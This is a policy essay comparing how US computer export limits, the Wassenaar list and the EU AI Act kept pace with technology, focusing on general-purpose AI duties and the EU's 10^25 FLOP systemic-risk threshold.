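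In 2006 the government replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

An ordinary computer reached the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which made it especially good at some military simulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 weight for ordinary computers a "rough approximation".

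The new formula didn't solve the problem of clusters. Officials instead set the limit high enough to allow for what Chinese clusters could already do. They also dropped short numbers from the formula because these made home computers look too powerful. They could hardly have expected that developers would later train AI models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. APP therefore leaves out most of what makes a modern AI chip useful.

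### How Wassenaar members update their copies

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members, 33 countries in 2002 and 40 by 2006, agree by consensus on a list of military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. The agreement is voluntary, so a change to the list doesn't bind a country's exporters until that country puts it into law. The European Union does this for its member states through a common list. Each national list is a static copy, but Wassenaar members keep agreeing on changes to the shared list and updating their copies.

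The United States has taken anything from four months to well over a year to adopt changes to the computer limits:

- Members agreed to the APP formula in December 2005, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006, a little over four months later.
- Members revised the limits on microprocessors in February 2002. The United States followed in January 2003, 11 months later.
- Members raised the general limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) dates the American change to 10 December 2003, a year later.
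- Members raised the APP limit in December 2009. The president's report to Congress, which had to come first, was dated 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. That delay was 14 months before the waiting period even began.

Congress's reporting requirement made the last update the slowest of the four, even though it was routine. The United States has more export control officials than most members and helped write these changes, so its record may be better than average.

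Wassenaar members sometimes relax their export limits without waiting for each other. When the United States raised its tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, the Wassenaar limit was still 28,000, so American companies could sell machines that their foreign competitors needed a licence to export. The Commerce Department argued that it had only widened an exception and left the formal limit alone. GAO answered that the practical effect was the same, and other members complained.

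Consensus also lets one member hold up the rest. By late 2001 most members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The United States refused, partly because a defence act passed by Congress required it to use MTOPS, and the outdated limit stayed on the international list.

Even so, Wassenaar members have a much better arrangement than most jurisdictions that copy rules. Unlike a country that copies the EU AI Act, they get a regular reminder to update their rules and have a say in what the update contains.

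### The AI Diffusion Rule

Some experts wanted limits that would adjust automatically. The ideas that GAO collected in 2000 included one from Sandia National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, for tying the limit to the speed of chips that had recently entered mass production. Others proposed requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's top 500. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that sales have nothing to do with national security. The government adopted neither idea.

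It did put an automatic adjustment into a rule for AI models 25 years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule extended controls on AI chips and also covered model weights, which are a model's parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

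Exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. An earlier American executive order had used the same figure. The bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the limit was to apply only "initially", and companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

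The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Without this second exemption, an exporter would have needed a licence for a closed model even when foreign buyers could download a better one for nothing. If training compute is the measure of power, the two conditions together amount to:

limit = the higher of 10^26 FLOP and the compute of the best open-weight model

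If a developer had released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have stopped needing a licence that day. With computers, exporters had to keep applying for licences until officials reviewed the limit and announced a new one, and the notification level rose only 60 or 180 days after a report to Congress. The clause also used an observable event, the release of a model, in place of forecasts like the one about 32-processor servers.

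Perkins Coie notes that the rule still covered a closed model built on an open-weight model if the developer's further training exceeded a set share.

The clause had weaknesses too. Any company in any country could have raised the American limit by publishing a large model, even one that the US government considered dangerous. The usual reply is that requiring a licence for a weaker closed model achieves little once a stronger open one is available, which is true if compute shows which model is stronger. But an inefficient open-weight model might use more compute than a closed one and still perform worse, and some developers do not disclose their compute at all. Comparing abilities directly would avoid these problems but leave exporters and officials arguing over which tests to use.

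The adjustment also could only relax the rule. As developers learned to train dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the clause would not have extended the controls to those models. The bureau would have had to lower the figure.

Based on compute alone, the clause would have had no effect at first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the limit.

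Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department began rescinding it and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Officials therefore never had to decide which open-weight model was best, or whether a particular closed model was weaker than it.

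## The EU AI Act and its general-purpose AI amendments

The American government had to keep replacing its computer export limits after they took effect, whereas the EU's legislators had to rewrite the AI Act before they passed it because the first draft did not clearly cover models like the one behind ChatGPT. Countries that copied the EU's text in 2021, 2022 and 2024 would have ended up with very different laws.

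The European Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The Council, where ministers from the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament each draft amendments, then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help in meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the chair, called the presidency, drafts the Council's compromise texts.

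### Sorting AI by its purpose

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on high-risk AI, required some other systems (such as chatbots) to disclose that they were AI, and left the rest alone, including software that ranked songs. A system could be high-risk because it was part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use appeared on a list in Annex III. The list covered eight areas, including education, policing and employment, where it applied to software that ranked job applicants.

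Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Its duties included managing the system's risks, checking its training data, writing technical documentation, keeping logs and making human oversight possible.

Whether these duties applied usually depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The EU regulates many physical products this way, and the approach works well for products with a single use. In the subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compare applying this approach to general-purpose AI with fitting a square peg into a round hole.

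General-purpose AI was already on sale when the AI Act was proposed. OpenAI had opened access to its GPT-3 language model ten months earlier, in June 2020. It advertised a "general-purpose 'text in, text out' interface" for virtually any task in English, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline of the Act's drafting published by the digital policy think tank Open Future.

Suppose an American developer sells access to a large language model over the internet, and a small software company in Lyon uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the original AI Act proposal, the Lyon company is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. But it has no access to the model's training data, so it cannot check it, and it can do little about a flaw in the model. The developer could check the data and address the flaw, but the proposal did not make clear whether it had to.

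### The warnings of August 2021

Researchers pointed this out within four months, in the Commission's public consultation. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 and described a company adapting a general language model for legal or medical decisions. They found it unclear whether that company or the model's developer had to comply, and warned of loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the problem "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

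They also noticed that the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list only within the eight existing areas. A digital assistant that gave people financial, legal or medical advice did not seem to fit any of them. They doubted that the Commission would use its updating powers quickly enough, because the bodies that maintain arms control lists had struggled to update those lists quickly.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point in the same consultation. Brakel (2021) wrote in *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* that "Future AI systems will be even more generalised than GPT-3." He wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

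### From exemption to postponed duties

The Council's first proposal exempted developers of general-purpose systems. Under Article 52a of the Slovenian presidency's text, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) dates to 29 November 2021, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Any company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would become the provider and take on all the duties. The presidency reasoned in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that the developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied.

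The Lyon company would then have carried the whole burden. Lilian Edwards, a law professor writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that such a company would almost certainly have no right to see the training data or to demand changes to the model. One commenter in the online forum thread *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* wrote that "developers of general AI will basically be unregulated", but thought this better than regulating them badly.

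The French presidency reversed the approach on 13 May 2022. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and gave developers duties of their own if their systems "may be used" for high-risk purposes. Developers would have to manage risks, check training data, write documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. The French left out the duties on logs and human oversight, presumably because these depend on how a customer sets up the product. Since general-purpose systems lack an intended purpose, the text redefined "intended purpose" as "possible use" for them.

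Developers could avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

The Future of Life Institute had argued for duties of this kind, and in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) it also recommended changes to the new articles. It reasoned that companies can apply general-purpose software to new areas faster than the EU can pass new laws, so the Act should cover such software by default. The US government replied in a paper later that year that developers often cannot see what customers do with their systems, and that some developers would find it impossible to manage the risks.

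Both sides had a point, because assessing a risk properly takes both the developer's knowledge of the model and the customer's knowledge of how it will be used. The French text required developers to share information with their customers, which helps customers assess risks. It is less clear how a developer should manage the risks of every possible use.

The Czech presidency dealt with the argument by postponing the decision. Under its version of Article 4b, the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only once the Commission had adopted "implementing acts", detailed rules that need the approval of a committee of member states. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the deadline would have been February 2026. Until the Commission adopted them, the article would have required the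 American developer to do little more than cooperate with the Lyon company and give it the information it needed to comply.

The Council's proposed definition was also over-inclusive. It covered any system that its provider intended for "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". Mozilla (2022) pointed out in November that people were debating models like GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, but the proposed definitions also covered ordinary object-detection models that cloud companies were already renting out.

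The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The text was finished 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, although it looks like a response to ChatGPT because ministers adopted it on 6 December.

### Parliament's foundation models

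ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament had not yet settled its position. Its lead committees' draft report of April 2022 contained nothing on general-purpose AI, although its legal affairs committee proposed limited duties later that year.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Article 28b applied to "foundation models", models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It regulated the model itself, so the developer had duties regardless of how its customers used it. Before selling the model, the developer had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy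 and the rule of law. It had to involve independent experts in testing, register the model in an EU database and keep documentation for ten years. If the model generated text or images, the developer also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Unlike the Council's version, Parliament's imposed these duties without requiring further rules first, and developers could not avoid them by excluding high-risk uses. The duties applied equally to open-source models. Some would have been hard to meet, such as the requirement to achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability when nobody could explain in any detail how a large language model reached its answers.

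The European Parliament did more for the Lyon company than the Council did. Its amendments required the original developer to provide documentation and technical access, and made unfair contract terms unenforceable if a large company had imposed them on a small one.

### The December 2023 agreement

The Council's duties applied to systems that might have a high-risk use, while Parliament's applied to models before anyone had built them into a product. In early October 2023 the Commission suggested a two-tier compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most significant. A draft of 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), adopted this structure and described the duties for all models as "very limited".

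Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Under the final Act, the developer of any GPAI model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk have only the copyright and training-content duties.

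Suppose the American developer trained its closed model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and did not exclude high-risk uses. The table shows the duties it would have had under each version. The Lyon company would have had the full high-risk duties under every version.

| Text | Duties of the model's developer |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Unclear, probably none |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | None |
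| French presidency, May 2022 | Manage risks, check data, document the system, make it accurate and secure, cooperate with the Lyon company |
| Council, December 2022 | Inform and cooperate with the Lyon company; adapted high-risk duties only once the Commission adopts implementing acts |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce risks to health, rights, democracy and the environment; involve independent experts; register the model; summarise copyrighted training data |
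| Final Act, 2024 | Document the model, inform the Lyon company, respect copyright, summarise training content; also evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report incidents and secure it |

### Whether ChatGPT exposed an obsolete law

Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" the EU's legislators in 2023. This history could be taken as proof that regulators are always too late. A harsher view is that ChatGPT showed the AI Act was obsolete before it had passed.

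Uuk (2026) calls this story incomplete in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He argues that people spotted the gap early, that the Council was already working on it, and that legislators changed the text as the technology changed. He says ChatGPT only made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at FLI and helped shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk there, so he knows the drafting well but also has a stake in its reputation.

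The drafts support him on the dates. Clarke and colleagues described the problem more than 15 months before ChatGPT was released, and the French presidency drafted duties for developers six months before the release. Anyone who read those documents would have known that such models existed.

Uuk's account of the Council's response is less well supported. He describes the Slovenian text as suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which is true, but the treatment it proposed was an exemption. He also says that by late 2022 member states had agreed that developers "should shoulder certain obligations", without mentioning that most of these depended on rules the Commission had yet to write. Parliament was the first to adopt a position that directly required developers to reduce the risks of their models, six months after ChatGPT was released.

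The 2021 proposal was already out of date when the Commission published it, as critics say, but they are wrong to blame ignorance, since legislators had the information and mostly lacked the political will. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while Parliament was still working on its amendments, so the slow first stage, which would normally have left the rules more outdated, gave legislators time to update them. If the EU had passed the Act in 18 months, it would probably have ended up with something like the Slovenian or Czech text, and changing that would have required a new law.

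### What a follower gets from each text

Foreign officials sometimes consult EU legislation before it is final. Japan's communications ministry, for example, has the Council of the EU's 2022 text of the AI Act on its website.

A jurisdiction that copied the Commission's 2021 text would get a workable law on hiring software, credit scoring and similar uses, but the law would put nearly all the duties on companies like the one in Lyon. This would suit a country poorly if its companies mostly build on foreign models, because the law would burden local firms but not their foreign suppliers.

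The Council's 2022 text looks more modern but might do little more. The Commission never wrote the implementing acts for Article 4b, because the article did not survive the negotiations. A jurisdiction that copied the article would have to write those rules itself. Until it did, developers would have to give their business customers information and cooperation but do little else, and the text's broad definition of general-purpose AI would leave many ordinary software companies unsure what rules they would face.

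The 2024 text places real duties on developers, and a jurisdiction that copies it can probably enforce the simplest ones easily, since developers already produce the documents for the EU. The duties on systemic risk are harder to copy because a regulator needs people who understand model evaluations to judge whether a developer has done them properly. Few jurisdictions could match the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, which according to Uuk has more than 125 staff and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

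### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

Drafting continued after the Act was adopted in 2024, because it states the duties of general-purpose AI developers in general terms and leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in writing the code, and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

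The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can demand information, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU can revise the code of practice without amending the Act, which should help the rules keep up with the technology. But a jurisdiction that copied the Act in 2024 also copied a reference to a code that did not yet exist. It can now write its own code, which takes expertise, or accept compliance with the European one. The second option works like a dynamic reference and brings in the EU's updates with almost no extra work.

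The EU has also changed the Act itself. Negotiators agreed on an amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, on 6 May 2026, and ambassadors confirmed the text a week later (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

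The wording that negotiators settled in December 2023 will therefore be four years old when it first applies to the Lyon company, and the underlying idea of sorting systems by intended purpose will be more than six and a half years old. The duties for GPAI developers, which were not in the 2021 proposal, took effect only 20 months after they were agreed. They will have applied for more than two years before the high-risk duties at the centre of that proposal take effect.

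A jurisdiction that copied the Act's original dates along with its text could end up enforcing the high-risk duties before the EU does, with no European experience to learn from. It could also postpone the duties, but only by amending its own law.

The Omnibus also fills a gap that appeared within two years of the 2024 text. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the Omnibus bans AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A jurisdiction that copied the 2024 text and never updated it would lack this ban.

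### How far the Act reaches AI agents

The Act never mentions AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for example by browsing websites, running code and sending emails. The Future of Life Institute asked negotiators in *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (July 2023) to make sure the law also covered systems that can act or plan over longer periods. The final text's definition of an AI system is certainly wide enough to cover agents, since it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". But few duties apply to a system just because it meets that definition.

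The Act deals with agents mainly through the models behind them. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models must assess risks including loss of control over a model.

These duties apply only to the model's developer. A startup might build an agent on someone else's model and connect it to customers' email and bank accounts. The developer may never have tested the model with those connections, and the startup has no duty to assess systemic risk unless it has modified the model enough to count as a developer itself. The startup also doesn't have to provide for human oversight unless the agent has a high-risk use. Personal assistants that give financial or legal advice, which Clarke and colleagues worried about in 2021, are still mostly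 outside the high-risk list.

When one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office can oversee both, with exceptions set out in the Omnibus. When a startup builds an agent on another company's model, national authorities supervise the agent and can ask the AI Office for help if they cannot get the information they need about the model.

Agents also make it harder to say what a system's purpose is. Under the final Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That seems to cover an employer who tells an office agent to rank job applicants, although the employer would then have to document a system it did not build. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the employer only asks the agent to deal with a full inbox and the agent ranks the job applications it finds there.

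## The EU's training-compute threshold and the power to update it

The EU had to pass an amending law to postpone its high-risk duties. The threshold for systemic risk is easier to change, because the European Commission can replace the 10^25 FLOP figure through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, and it was still in the Act at the end of July 2026, a year after the Commission first planned to brief national governments on updating it.

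### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Under the official text of *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission elsewhere explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article calls for assessing them with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), but it doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score would qualify.

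A developer would struggle to apply that test alone, so the article presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. Because this is only a presumption, a model trained with less compute can still have systemic risk, and one trained with more may turn out not to.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users.

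The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so waiting for the decision before complying is risky. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

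Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, so it is hard to show that it has neglected that duty. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes that a delegated act could add further thresholds as well as change the existing one.

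The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it.

### Why 10^25

The Commission says the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, and that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computation developers use. Its *Data on AI Models* identifies OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above the threshold.

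Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. When negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023, the threshold also covered a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google had announced Gemini two days earlier, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2, from the American startup Inflection, was almost exactly at the threshold. The threshold therefore covered three or four models from two or three companies, depending on whether Inflection-2 is counted. A few weeks earlier, American officials had chosen a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have covered none of these models.

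The Act's preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says the Commission should adjust it over time, so the drafters knew they were describing the models of 2023.

### More models cross the line

By mid-2025, Epoch's list had grown to 33 models, including one that Meta was still training. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 belonged on it. The list stops there, but if developers only kept up their 2024 pace of announcing about two such models a month, the total would be close to 70 by December 2026.

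These counts are approximate because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Where possible, Epoch calculates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^25 could therefore easily be below the threshold. The AI Office has better information about the models that developers report to it.

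The number of models also overstates how many companies have to comply. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that has built a testing programme for one model can reuse much of it for the next. The burden is heavier for developers with one or two models on the list, such as the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Bigger budgets and cheaper chips both increase the compute used in training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so the chips for a run that cost €50 million in 2023 would cost about €15 million three years later. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU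 threshold. Developers may well have done larger runs without disclosing them.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A rule meant for the most advanced models would then mostly cover far less advanced ones.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, so in mid-2025 the change would have left the other 23 below the threshold. But at fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a more detailed method. It projected the largest training run from trends in spending, chips and training time, assumed that smaller runs would be spread out below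 it much as in the past, and counted those above each threshold. Its central projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly the number that had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. For 2030, it projected 235 models, or 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed.

### The same ability for less computation

While more models cross the threshold, developers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less training. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by the same factor every year, then:

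compute needed = 10^25 FLOP ÷ (yearly gain)^(years since 2023)

The yearly gain is unsettled and depends on which abilities and models are compared. The table shows how much computation in 2026 would match 10^25 FLOP in 2023 at three assumed rates of gain.

| Assumed yearly gain | Compute needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |

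At a threefold gain, a developer could now match a model that just reached the threshold in 2023 with a twenty-seventh of the computation. That would be close to 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. At a fivefold gain, the developer would need less than 10^23 FLOP.

Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, may be an example. It took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but in Epoch's test of its own estimates, its benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. The gap is within the method's usual error, so it proves little by itself. Epoch also reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for some of that fall, so it does not show how quickly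 training is becoming more efficient, but it suggests that models of a given ability are getting smaller or more efficient.

Whether the threshold is now too high or too low depends on what systemic risk means. The Commission says the risk comes from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and that society may adapt to older ones. On that view, a cheap 2026 model with GPT-4's abilities is no longer a concern, and the threshold should rise along with the largest training runs. But if a model is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon, it does not become safer when a better model appears. It becomes cheaper to build, and more people can build it, so the threshold should fall.

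Both views have some support in the Act. Its preamble mentions help with weapons as an example of systemic risk, but its definition of high-impact capabilities is clearly relative, so the Commission would have a firmer legal basis for raising the threshold than for lowering it.

### When training compute is a poor guide to ability

The threshold made most sense when developers improved models mainly by pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. More pretraining improved models fairly predictably. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that this period might be ending, and that AI laws in several countries would then become less effective just as new risks appeared. Caputo cited reports that leading companies were disappointed by their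 latest large pretraining runs, and researchers' worries that good training text was running out.

Training runs have kept growing since then, so the prediction that scaling would stall has not held up well. But Caputo was right that developers would find other ways to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long working notes before they answer. Since that release, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of that gap may exist because companies put most of their effort into reasoning models.

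Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The compute used for this counts towards the threshold, since the Act's preamble includes everything developers do to improve a model before release. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also have an annex on training compute. But 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning does not improve a model in the same way as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in ability.

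Computation a model uses while answering does not count toward the threshold. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it writes 100,000 tokens of working notes first, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same. The customer often chooses how long the model works, so the developer may not control how capable the model is in use.

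In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens written by a model with a trillion parameters:

- training the smaller model takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- writing the training text takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but adding that to the compute used to train the distilled model still gives only about a fifth of the threshold. The most natural reading leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, which may have been hundreds of times greater. If another company built that model, the distiller may not know how much compute it took anyway.

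In principle, the Act can deal with all of this. Developers must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computation was used to train it, and the Commission can designate models that nobody reports. In practice, Caputo expects the threshold to work as a cutoff, because it gives a clear answer and the capability test does not. He also notes that designation relies on officials knowing which models to look at, which is easy when a handful of leading companies make the capable models but much harder when dozens of smaller ones do.

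### Three years at the same figure

The Commission has considered changing the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that it would tell member states about its plans at a meeting on 18 September. He wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws.

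No change followed that autumn. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that placed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent items. The threshold review mainly responds to complaints that the Act covers too many models, while clearer criteria would help officials find capable models that the threshold misses.

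*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens of models were about to cross it. Legislators could then have changed the figure themselves when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but they did not. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have announced a new figure or designated a model since then, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

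The EU has begun enforcing its rules with the old figure still in place. The European Commission says its staff have been discussing safety practices with developers of the most advanced models since 2025. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

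Three years is not unusually long for a limit of this kind. The American limit on computer exports stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, even though officials could have raised it sooner. The Commission also had the legal power to act, and its procedure is quick by EU standards, but someone still has to choose a new number and defend it. The old one stays in force until then.

### Adaptability and predictability

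Companies have good reasons to want a stable threshold. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and has to arrange safety testing and security at the same time. If the threshold moved every few months, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could not tell which duties it would have when it released the model.

Raising the threshold causes much less disruption than lowering it. After an increase, some developers have prepared for duties they no longer have, while a decrease imposes new duties on companies that deliberately stayed below the line, perhaps for models already on sale. Companies just above the line also have a reason to lobby for an increase, whereas nobody gains commercially from a decrease. An open-ended power to adjust the threshold is therefore likely to produce increases, even if the more serious problem is that capable models can be trained with less compute.

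Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch's list, with two models at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second estimate is the same as GPT-4's, so if Epoch is right, any threshold high enough to exempt both Mistral models would also exempt GPT-4. Exempting GPT-4 is reasonable on the relative view of systemic risk, since many models have overtaken it, but harder to defend if the aim was to have developers check for particular dangers.

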